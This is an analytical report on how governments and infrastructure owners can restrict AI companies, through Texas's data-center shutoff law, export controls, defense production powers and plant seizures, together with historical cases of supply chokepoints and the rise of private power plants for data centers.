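Texas has also given power companies a way to turn off data centers that are already running. Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect to the state's grid from January 2026. When a power shortage could collapse the grid, ERCOT orders power companies to cut off some customers, and the law allows them to include these large users. Each one must have shutoff equipment before it can connect, according to Utility Dive. Legislators were thinking of a 2021 winter storm, when at least 246 people died and millions of households lost power while some industrial sites kept it.

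This power applies only in a grid emergency, although critics and supporters both call it a "kill switch." A governor could not use it just because they objected to what a company was doing with its AI. A data center that is cut off can also run on backup generators while its fuel lasts. The rule does not cover data centers that connected before 2026, sites that never connect to the grid, or customers for whom a power cut would endanger life. But the switches would already be in place, so a future legislature that wanted to disconnect data centers for other reasons would only have to change the law.

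Senate Bill 6 also regulates contracts in which an existing power plant agrees to supply a large new customer next door. ERCOT has 120 days to study such a deal, and the regulator then has 60 days to attach conditions, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The conditions might require the data center to use less power in an emergency. Lawyers for Crusoe, which is building a Stargate site in Abilene, objected that the 180-day review would be unfair to developers who had already invested billions. The rule doesn't apply if the customer owns most of the plant, which gives AI companies one more reason to buy their power suppliers.

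In May and June 2021, China's authorities ordered bitcoin miners to close, and local power companies cut off their electricity. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to none that researchers could detect in July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By the end of August, the US share had doubled to 35%. Around a fifth of the world's mining was back in China by the start of 2022, apparently in secret. An AI data center would be harder to move or hide than a shed full of mining machines, so a similar order might be more effective against AI, though it would also destroy far more value.

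### Controlling exports

A government can decide which foreign customers an important supplier in its territory may serve. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In late 2023 it also partly revoked a license to ship some less advanced machines that Chinese customers had already ordered. These restrictions gave the Dutch state something to bargain with at the expense of ASML's shareholders, who lost the sales.

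Governments can also charge for permission to export. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In August it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia owned the design and had willing customers, but either government could prevent a sale.

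An export ban, like a supplier's refusal to sell, leaves customers with the chips and machines they already have, though a ban on spare parts and repairs would gradually affect those too.

### Forcing an owner to supply

The powers described so far let governments stop owners from doing something, but a government may also need to make an unwilling owner supply its product. In the United States, the main source of that power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require a company to accept an order that serves national defense and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The law defines national defense broadly enough to include energy supplies and disaster relief. A company that obeys is protected from claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. A manager who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

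In January 2001, President Clinton used the Defense Production Act, among other powers, to order gas suppliers to keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility. The suppliers had gas and pipelines, but were refusing to sell because the utility was running out of money and might never pay. The order forced them to deliver anyway. President Bush extended it, then let it lapse in early February.

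The government can also stop an owner from closing a plant. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy to keep a coal-fired plant in Michigan available, eight days before the company was due to close it, and has renewed the order several times. The department relied on the Federal Power Act, which allows such orders in an emergency. If an owner tried to shut a power plant to halt an AI company, a government that sided with the AI company could probably use the same law to keep the plant open.

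Governments can compel a company most effectively when it already makes what they want. Filling an existing order sooner is fairly simple, but a company that has to develop something new can do it slowly or badly, and officials may be unable to tell whether the company is reluctant or the work is really difficult.

### Taking a plant over

The best-known American attempt to seize an industry failed in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared that a strike would leave the army short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government, so little changed inside them. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*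 that Truman had no legal authority to seize the mills. The government returned them to their owners, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

*Youngstown* limits presidents more than it limits the government as a whole. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, and later courts have often followed that opinion. The original Defense Production Act did allow the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. If Congress passed a law allowing the seizure of data centers, *Youngstown* would not prevent it. The Constitution would still require the government to pay for them, and the largest fleets are worth hundreds of billions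 of dollars.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to intervene at Nexperia, which makes the cheap chips that Honda ran short of that year. No minister had used the 1952 law before. It let him block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year without taking its shares. He feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving its technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Zhang, at the request of other Nexperia managers, and put nearly all the shares under an administrator.

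These measures gave the Dutch firm legal control of Nexperia's headquarters, but most of its European-made chips went to China for assembly. On October 4 China banned exports from the Dongguan plant. The Chinese subsidiary told its employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the head office stopped sending it silicon wafers. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after China had begun to allow chip exports again. The court kept its measures in place and in February 2026 ordered an investigation into how Zhang had run the company.

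China never disputed that the Dutch could make law in the Netherlands, but the plant was in Dongguan, where China had police, customs officers and cooperative local managers and the Dutch had none. The standoff hurt carmakers around the world within weeks. A government trying to take over an AI chip company would face a similar problem on a much larger scale, since the company's designers, fabs, packaging plants and equipment suppliers may be in five different countries.

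### When the supplier sets conditions on the state

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier tries to restrict a government. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic is a model developer that rents most of its computers, so the dispute did not test an infrastructure owner's veto, but such an owner might ask for similar assurances.

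In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. Hegseth chose the designation, which restricts the use of Anthropic's products in defense work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

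Courts have since split over the government's two designations, which rested on different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

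So far, Anthropic has been able to refuse, but it could not make the Pentagon accept its conditions. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI instead. A supplier without competitors would have been in a stronger position, though the government would also have had more reason to compel it to supply. The appeals court's reasoning may matter to infrastructure owners too, because a cloud company can likewise interfere after the sale by closing a customer's account. Governments that accept the Pentagon's argument might prefer to own their data centers, or insist on contracts that give the owner no say.

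### Blocking new building and stopping what runs

Most of the measures American states took in 2026 apply only to projects that have not opened. The Texas audit does not affect operating data centers (Linklaters, *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*), and New York's order covers only new ones. New York legislators have also drafted rules that might affect existing facilities. One bill would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact*), but the state set it aside while the pause was in effect.

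Governments can block a planned project more easily than they can close a finished one, partly because of the law. Once a company has a permit and a finished building, it has property that the government usually can't destroy or take without a hearing and often compensation. A company that has only applied for a permit has just a hope of building something. Closing a running data center is also harder politically because its customers notice within minutes, while voters rarely miss one that never opened.

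The faster the industry is growing, the more a government can achieve by blocking new building. Suppose total computing power multiplies by g each year and a ban stops all additions for one year. By the end of that year, total computing power is lower than it would have been by a fraction 1 − 1/g. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the reduction is 70%. At 10% yearly growth, it is only 9%. Real pauses take longer to have an effect because projects that already have permits go ahead, and no single government can impose a pause worldwide.

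The power to refuse permits is therefore strongest now, while most of the AI-run economy is unbuilt. Once the machines are in place, a government that wants to change how their owners use them will need a law that covers operating plants, such as an expanded Senate Bill 6 or a tax. If it waits until then to pass one, it may have to do so over the objections of companies that have become much richer.

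### Why governments hold back

Developers can often build elsewhere. Grid operators complain that many developers request connections in several places and wait to see which comes through first. Some experts expect 80% to 90% of the data centers in US connection queues never to be built, partly because of these duplicate requests. Texas has a quarter of the planned US build-out. If it turned all of that away and half went to other states, the country would lose an eighth of the total. Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by writing that data centers in space were looking appealing.

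A pause across many states would be harder to escape. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July 2026. Only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and neither governor signed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat like Ocasio-Cortez, objects that it would hand AI over to China. His objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against temporary conditions, because moving a planned data center to another country also takes years.

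Officials also depend on the companies for information. ERCOT's audit consists largely of questions to developers, and by November 5 it had answers for 93% of the large electricity users it was asking about. A regulator can check a land title or a water permit, but it has to rely on the company's account of much of what will happen inside the building. A government that wants to run the plant itself depends on the company more. Truman left the steel companies' presidents in charge because they knew how to make steel, and an official who took over a leading chip fab would need its engineers even more.

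Tax revenue gives governments another reason for caution. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, gets well over a third of its property tax revenue from them, so it could hardly afford to drive them out. Texas has exempted large data centers from sales tax on their equipment since 2015, so it has less to lose in taxes if they leave. Hinojosa wants to repeal the exemption, and 23 state senators back a bill to do so. If they succeed, the state will collect more money and have a larger stake in keeping data centers open.

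Governments and essential services also use data centers. When Texas was writing the rules for Senate Bill 6, the industry warned that a power company might disconnect data centers that serve hospitals, emergency services and banks. As more public services move onto the same machines as commercial AI, a government can switch off fewer data centers without cutting off its own hospitals or police.

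## How long did earlier chokepoints last?

Infrastructure owners have leverage only until their customers find a substitute. Buyers of nitrate, rubber, oil, gas and rare earths have all depended on suppliers they could not easily replace, and ending that dependence took from about a year to several decades.

| Case | Controlled share | What the supplier wanted | What it got | Time until a substitute worked |
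| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chilean nitrate, from the 1880s | Almost 80% of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s | Tax revenue and higher prices | Both, for decades | About 30 years |
| Natural rubber, 1942 | About 90% of world supply | Nothing from the US | Nothing | About 2 years |
| Arab oil, 1973 | About a third of world oil | Israeli withdrawal from occupied land | Statements of support from Europe and Japan | About 12 years |
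| Russian gas, 2022 | 45% of EU gas imports | Payment in rubles, then an end to sanctions | Rubles from some buyers | About 1 year |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010 | About 97% of mining | Probably the release of a ship's captain | His release | 2 to 3 years, for mining only |
| Chinese rare earths and gallium, from 2023 | 90% of rare-earth processing, 99% of gallium | Relief from US export controls and tariffs | A pause in some of them | None yet |

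### Chilean nitrate

In the late nineteenth century, farmers needed nitrate for fertilizer and armies needed it for explosives. The only large deposits were in the Atacama Desert, which Chile had taken from Peru and Bolivia in a war. In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four fifths of the world's nitrogen, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

The Chilean government charged an export tax of about £2.54 a ton on nitrate, which brought in 45% of its tax revenue between 1885 and 1914. The mining companies tried to raise prices too. Carrera Galleguillos (2020), in *Quasi-experiments in Competition and Public Policy*, finds that they formed five cartels between 1884 and 1909, which cut output by about 18%. But the higher prices attracted newcomers. Under the last two cartels, the number of new plants rose from five a year to nine. Carrera Galleguillos estimates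 that the fourth cartel's original members would have earned 39% more if they had kept newcomers out. The export tax was harder to escape because every new plant in the desert had to pay it.

Chemists developed the real substitute. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the nitrate would run out and urged his colleagues to get nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber did this in a laboratory in 1909 by combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. The German company BASF opened the first industrial-scale plant in September 1913, according to its *Fertilizer out of thin air* (2013). By then Chile's share had fallen to just over half, partly because gasworks and coke plants were selling more by-product ammonia.

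Germany bought a third of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 and none in 1915. The British navy had won control of the sea route in December 1914 and blockaded Germany; Chile had not refused to sell. The German government was already short of ammunition and gave ammonia production the highest priority, according to *1914*, a page of BASF's company history. In 1915 BASF began turning ammonia into nitric acid for explosives on a large scale. Without that acid, Germany might have run out of munitions that year. German farmers still went short of fertilizer, and harvests suffered.

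Chile's nitrate industry lasted much longer than its leverage. It produced 3.2 million tons in 1929, up from 2.8 million in 1913, but by then it had to compete with synthetic nitrogen on price. When the Depression came, the government gave up its export tax in return for half of a new national monopoly, Cosach. Time magazine reported a few years later that Chile's president had ordered Cosach's liquidation. The industry recovered by the Second World War, according to *Fertilizer for Victory*, a paper on Chile's wartime trade with the United States, but farmers and armies could by then use synthetic nitrogen instead.

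### Rubber before and after Pearl Harbor

Rubber growers had the same problem as the nitrate cartels. In 1922 Britain limited exports from its Asian colonies, which grew about 70% of the world's rubber. The price rose from less than 20 cents a pound to more than $1.20 in July 1925. Small farmers in the Dutch East Indies, who were outside the scheme, sold more rubber, and American companies recycled more of it. Britain ended the limits in 1928.

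In early 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, cutting the United States off from about 90% of the world's natural rubber. Japan wanted the rubber for itself and made no demands, so this episode is evidence about how long it takes to replace a lost supply, but not about bargaining.

The United States had about a million tons of rubber in stock and had been using about 600,000 tons a year. The stock would have lasted about 20 months without rationing, or about 30 months if people used a third less. The government rationed tires from January 1942. Later that year it rationed gasoline nationwide, mainly so that people would drive less and wear out fewer tires.

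Meanwhile the government spent about $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants and had private companies run them and share their patents. Synthetic output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to 230,000 in 1943 and more than 700,000 in 1944, which was more rubber than the country had used in a normal year. German chemists had invented a suitable rubber more than a decade earlier, and American companies knew what was in it.

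The government kept the synthetic rubber plants until 1955, so cheap natural rubber could not drive them out of business after the war. But natural rubber still makes up a little under half of the world's rubber supply, and aircraft tires depend on it.

### The 1973 oil embargo

On October 17, 1973, while Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, Arab oil producers agreed to cut their output every month until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967. Within days they also stopped selling oil to the United States, and then to the Netherlands, because both countries supported Israel. By November they had cut production by 4.4 million barrels a day, which the economist James Hamilton puts at 7.5% of world output.

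The embargo on particular countries achieved little. Oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that could still buy it and sent other oil to the Americans and the Dutch. The general cut in output mattered more because nobody could avoid it. The official price of Saudi crude rose from $3.01 a barrel in early October to $11.65 in January. Gulf producers had announced a rise to $5.12 the day before they agreed on the cuts, so the cuts don't explain the whole increase. The economists Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian attribute much of the rest to inflation and strong demand.

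In November the European Community and Japan both called for Israel to withdraw, and the Arab producers eased the cuts for them. In January the United States arranged a partial Israeli pullback near the Suez Canal. Most producers ended their embargo against the United States in March, though Israel still held nearly all the occupied land.

High prices lasted much longer than the embargo. Companies had found oil in Alaska and the North Sea before 1973, but the first Alaskan oil did not come through the new pipeline until 1977. Power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, and American law required carmakers to sell more efficient cars. A second price shock in 1979 strengthened all these efforts. The share of the world's oil supplied by OPEC, which includes several non-Arab producers, fell from about half in 1973 to about 30% in 1985. Saudi Arabia had cut its production by more than two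 thirds to support the price. It then gave up, and the price fell by about half in 1986.

### Russian gas

Europe replaced most of its Russian pipeline gas much faster. Russia supplied 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it demanded payment in rubles and cut off several countries that refused, including Poland and Bulgaria. It also reduced deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline to Germany, then stopped them in early September. The Kremlin said they would not fully resume until the West lifted its sanctions. Later that month, explosions wrecked the pipeline, so Russia could no longer offer to restart deliveries through it.

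The European gas price reached about €340 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, up from around €20 in an ordinary year. EU governments set aside roughly €650 billion to help people and businesses with energy costs. Several large buyers accepted Russia's arrangement for paying in rubles, and Canada waived its sanctions to return a repaired Nord Stream turbine. But the EU kept its own sanctions and continued arming Ukraine.

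Russia's pipeline deliveries to the EU fell from about 140 billion cubic meters in 2021 to about 25 billion in 2023. The EU replaced some of this with liquefied gas shipped from the United States and elsewhere, and it used 13% less gas in 2022. Germany built its first import terminal for liquefied gas in about 200 days, using a moored ship that turns the liquid back into gas. By mid-2023 the gas price had fallen to around €30 per megawatt-hour.

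Europe was lucky that the winter was mild and Chinese demand for gas was weak. It also outbid poorer countries for the available cargoes, and countries such as Pakistan ran short of fuel. Buyers can replace a supplier this way only if most of the world isn't trying to do the same at the same time.

Russia also lost its best customers. Gazprom, its state-controlled gas company, reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years for 2023. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end its remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027.

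### Why China's rare-earth leverage came back

In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths. It had just cut that year's export quota by about 40% when Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat in September, near islands that both countries claim. Traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain within days of those reports, and shipments returned to normal about two months later. China denied imposing an embargo. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong, researchers in Australia, examined Japan's import records and found no uniform drop, so it is still unclear how much China withheld.

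The prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold between the start of 2010 and mid-2011, then lost most of that gain within about two years. Manufacturers used less, and smugglers got around China's export quotas. The Australian company Lynas, with Japanese backing, opened a mine and a refinery, and the American company Molycorp reopened an old mine in California. China dropped the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who had advised the Pentagon, concluded in 2014, before the quotas ended, that the market had already taken away most of China's leverage.

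Lower prices then helped bankrupt Molycorp in 2015. For years, the next owner of its mine sent the ore to China because almost nobody else could process it. China's share of rare earth mining had fallen to around 70% by the early 2020s, but its customers had found new ore without building enough refineries to process it.

Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral in his study with reported reserves, control is least concentrated at the deposits and most concentrated at the refineries. He concludes that countries could reduce their dependence by building refineries, since the deposits are fairly widespread. They may also need to build chemical plants, because China makes over 90% of many of the chemicals that refineries use (Castellet Nogués, *Before Minerals*, 2026).

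### The Chinese controls since 2023

China began licensing exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, shortly after Washington tightened its own restrictions on chip technology. It added seven rare earths to the licensing system in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. Licensing lets officials decide which customers to supply, and how quickly, without announcing an embargo. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of rare-earth magnets. Countries outside the dispute suffered too. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) describes weaknesses in the EU's supply that will be hard to fix.

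China announced much broader rare-earth controls in October 2025, then delayed them a month later after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. The delay followed an American promise to suspend a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese companies, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. That rule had drawn Nexperia into the dispute. American officials had usually described such restrictions as matters of national security, so suspending one was a substantial concession. But the United States was also threatening very high tariffs, and China had its own reasons to settle.

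The controls are now partly on hold. On November 9, 2026, China extended the pause on the October 2025 measures until January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Exporters still need licenses and can't sell to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). She notes that the second extension roughly matches the length of the tariff truce, which ends on January 10. By renewing the pauses for only two months at a time, China can bring up the minerals again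 in each round of trade talks.

China can also apply pressure to one country at a time. Gallium exports to Japan stopped for four months in 2026 before resuming, according to *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026).

Three years after the first licenses, gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much outside China as they did in 2023. *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news article that relays a Reuters report, gives S&P Global's forecasts for gallium. Producers outside China will be able to make about 20 tons a year by the end of 2026, about 678 tons less than customers there need. If eight announced projects all succeed, supply outside China will reach 386 tons in 2030, and customers there will still have to buy about 65% of their gallium from China.

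Growing demand accounts for much of this continued dependence. S&P Global expects world demand for gallium to rise about 12% a year, partly because of AI. If demand outside China stayed at its 2026 level of roughly 700 tons, the same eight projects would meet 55% of it instead of 35%. An industry that doubles every year or two would find it even harder to replace a supplier, because it would need several times as much of the substitute by the time the new plants opened.

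Governments seem to have learned from Molycorp's failure. In 2025 the US government guaranteed the current owner of the Californian mine a ten-year minimum price for two of its main rare earths. The founder of the consultancy Project Blue thinks other countries could greatly reduce their dependence on China within five years, but are much less likely to end it.

### What made replacement fast or slow

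The fastest replacements used technology that already worked. BASF had been making synthetic ammonia for almost a year when the First World War began, and ships were already carrying liquefied gas when Russia cut its deliveries. Getting nitrogen from the air had taken much longer, because at first nobody knew how to do it on an industrial scale. On this evidence, a data center should be able to replace its power supplier fairly quickly, since many companies make generators, although there may be a waiting list. Replacing ASML's EUV machines should take much longer, since no other company sells a working one.

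A substitute also needs someone willing to pay for it, and finding them is the main obstacle to producing gallium outside China. Molycorp had no protection against falling prices, while the US government owned the country's synthetic rubber plants.

Suppliers that raised prices generally kept their leverage longer than those that cut customers off. Chile collected its nitrate tax for about fifty years, and high oil prices lasted about twelve years, but Russia lost most of its leverage over Europe within a year of cutting deliveries. These cases are only weak evidence that restraint preserves leverage, because the oil and gas cases also differ in how easily buyers could find other supplies. Chile probably kept its revenue for so long because chemists had no alternative ready.

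The wartime cases may make replacement look easier than it would be in peacetime, probably less because of money than because of the government's powers. The synthetic rubber plants cost about 0.4% of America's GDP in 1942. The same share today would be around $130 billion, less than the largest technology companies together now spend on data centers in a year. But the wartime government could ration tires, direct scarce steel to the new plants and make competing companies share patents. An AI company trying to replace a supplier today has none of these powers unless a government helps it.

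Human scientists and engineers developed all of these substitutes. AI might have shortened the search for a good catalyst to make ammonia, which took BASF's chemists thousands of experiments. It would have saved less time on synthetic rubber, because the Americans started with a known recipe and spent most of the two years building plants. The old replacement times are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI-run economy would need for research, but a better guide to how long it would need for construction, unless robots can build much faster than people did.

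### Threats that leave no record

A list of famous embargoes omits the threats that worked without being carried out. Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats will not materialize if the targets comply. In a 2003 study of economic sanctions, the political scientist Daniel Drezner found that many disputes ended before anyone imposed sanctions, and that those disputes produced larger concessions than the ones in which sanctions took effect.

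Quiet concessions could make replacement times look too short. Suppose ten countries each depend on a foreign supplier, and five could replace it in two years and five in ten years. All the suppliers make threats. Four of the five countries with slow replacements give in quietly, and so does one of the five with fast replacements. A historian would find only the five public disputes, with an average replacement time of 3.6 years, while the average for all ten countries is six years.

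Historians may also miss cases where leverage failed. A government that made a threat and got nothing has little reason to mention it, and a company that refused a demand may keep quiet to protect its relationship with the supplier. Even the famous 2010 dispute is unclear, since Japan might have released the captain for diplomatic reasons even without a threat over rare earths.

Clayton and colleagues use language models to look for some of the missing threats in what companies tell investors. Executives sometimes discuss threats that nobody has carried out. Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. This method could find a cloud provider's threat to an AI company if an executive mentioned it to investors, but not if both companies kept it secret.

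## How quickly are firms and states building around today's chokepoints?

AI companies and governments have begun to replace some of their electricity and chip suppliers, usually because of shortages rather than threats. They have made the most progress with electricity, since many manufacturers already sell generators. Chip buyers have found new designers much more easily than new factories.

### A data center with its own power plant

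A data center usually buys electricity from the grid through a meter and keeps generators only for emergencies. With behind-the-meter power, generators on the data center's side of the meter run every day. Most burn natural gas in turbines or large piston engines. Fuel cells also use gas but convert it to electricity chemically, without burning it.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes several ways to power data centers with on-site generation. Off-grid sites have no working connection to the public network, while others keep a partial one. For example, a data center that needs 1,000 megawatts might have 1,200 megawatts of generators and the right to import 250 megawatts from the grid. It wouldn't need the grid on an ordinary day, but if all its generators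 failed, it would have to shut down three quarters of its computers or find other power at once.

Holbrook and colleagues count binding orders for 75 gigawatts of equipment for AI data centers' own power plants, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone. They expect only about 3 gigawatts of US data center capacity to run on such power by the end of the year. The gap is partly due to the many spare generators an off-grid site needs. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, for example, plans 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for 1.3 gigawatts of computers. At that ratio, 75 gigawatts of equipment would run about 40 gigawatts of computers, more than ten times the 3 gigawatts expected by the end of the year.

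A separate count by the data firm Cleanview is similar. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas identifies 59 American projects that plan about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, over a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts was operating in mid-2026, and SpaceX's subsidiary xAI ran three quarters of it. Thomas expects roughly 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, he expects 13 gigawatts if every project with a signed tenant opens on time, and perhaps only 5 if many are late.

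The low figure may be the safer guide, because 60% of the planned capacity exists only as announcements or early plans. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the example of Fermi America, whose website describes its huge Texas project as under construction. Satellite images showed no noticeable activity there for months. The company had no tenant, so it couldn't raise the money to build.

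### What a private plant is worth

A power plant for an off-grid site with one gigawatt of computers typically costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues. They estimate that running finished models for customers, called inference, can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year, with over 90% left after direct costs. At that rate, an AI developer would earn back the price of the plant in about 20 days.

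Thomas puts the revenue at only $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year. Most of the gap between his figure and the $100 billion probably comes from measuring different businesses. His figure is close to what the owner of the computers gets in rent. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year. The $100 billion is what an AI developer might charge its own customers for using such machines.

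| Who earns the revenue | Revenue per gigawatt a year | Time to earn $5 billion | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer selling inference | $100 billion | about 20 days | about $11,400 |
| Owner renting out computers | $10–12 billion | 5 to 6 months | about $1,140–1,370 |

Both figures are estimates from firms that sell data to the industry. The higher one looks like a best case, since developers use many of their computers for research and training, which earn no revenue directly. Revenue also isn't the same as profit. The chips for a one-gigawatt site cost tens of billions of dollars, and a company waiting for power can delay buying some of them. The payback period for a landlord could therefore be several times longer than in the table. But a grid connection can take up to seven years in northern Virginia, according to Thomas's figures, so even a two-year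 payback would justify a private plant there.

A utility could lose much of its leverage over a data center if the owner can build its own power plant. On the same figures, the owner of a finished data center with its chips installed and no other source of power would pay up to about $1,100 per megawatt-hour rather than leave the machines idle. If the owner builds a plant and spreads the $5 billion over ten years, the plant costs about $57 per megawatt-hour, and gas at $4 per thousand cubic feet would add about $33. The utility could then charge roughly $90, plus something for the interest and maintenance the owner would save, before the owner preferred its own plant.

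American regulators wouldn't let a utility charge $1,000, so utilities have mostly used their position to impose delays and conditions. AEP Ohio signed up no new data centers between March 2023 and July 2025, and now makes large ones pay for most of the power they reserve. Thomas thinks this partly explains why Meta and others are building gas plants in Ohio. A 2025 state law also helps them by promising a decision on such plants within 45 days and requiring no public hearing.

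Many of these companies still want a grid connection later. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the American grid is available about 99.93% of the time, which leaves around six hours a year without power. A small data center in Nevada that runs mainly on solar panels and used car batteries was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of downtime a year. An operator can restart a training run after an interruption, but customers notice when a chatbot stops answering. Utilities can therefore still sell reliability, but their customers can run their own generators while they negotiate.

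### Who supplies the private plants

Five manufacturers account for 94% of the permitted or installed equipment that Thomas identified. Caterpillar has 33%, GE Vernova 32%, Bloom Energy 14%, INNIO Jenbacher 11% and ProEnergy 4%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,450, roughly the same as a market with four equal suppliers. That is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, and well above the score for cloud computing.

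Large gas turbines are the scarcest equipment, and the earliest open delivery slots are now after 2030. One buyer took over another's place in the queue for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. Buyers have turned to other machines. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s as generators. The data center developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a turbine.

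Established engine makers are expanding too. INNIO expects to increase production from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to around 10 by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders, up from 12 a year earlier. Generator makers can charge high prices for now, but they probably won't have this much leverage for long.

Gas pipelines could remain a chokepoint for longer. One Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of engines. At the same rate, and at $4 per thousand cubic feet, a one-gigawatt plant would burn about $290 million of gas a year. That is less than 3% of the rent its computers could earn, so the pipeline's owner can stop a business that earns far more than the gas costs. An operator can protect itself with a second pipeline, stored fuel or compressed gas delivered by truck.

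How long a gas pipeline takes to build depends partly on the approvals and land rights it needs. A 13-mile line in Louisiana, for power plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus over the grid, is scheduled to deliver its first gas 19 months after the federal application. Data center developers in Texas can build their own lines with fewer approvals. But a purely private line there carries no right to take land, so one unwilling owner can force the developer to change the route.

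Regulators can also stop a private plant by denying it an air permit. In most places, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant a year must go through a long federal review. A plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour and runs all year reaches that threshold at about 259 megawatts, far less than the largest data centers need.

Project Jupiter's developer split its gas plant into two applications and asked for a limit of 248.9 tons on one half, which could physically emit 521 tons. New Mexico's Environment Department replied that limits so close to the threshold weren't enforceable in practice. The developer lowered them to 245 tons, but withdrew both applications in April 2026 after more than 7,000 public comments. It then reapplied with fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. The state's supreme court halted that permit process in August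 and refused in September to let it resume. Texas, by contrast, authorized a proposed 560-megawatt fuel cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee.

Skilled workers may be the hardest input to increase quickly. The United States has about 10,200 boilermakers, who fit the high-pressure parts of the most efficient gas plants. Plants with piston engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, as does the data center next door. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. A finished plant also needs regular maintenance. One Caterpillar engine model, for example, is due for a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years.

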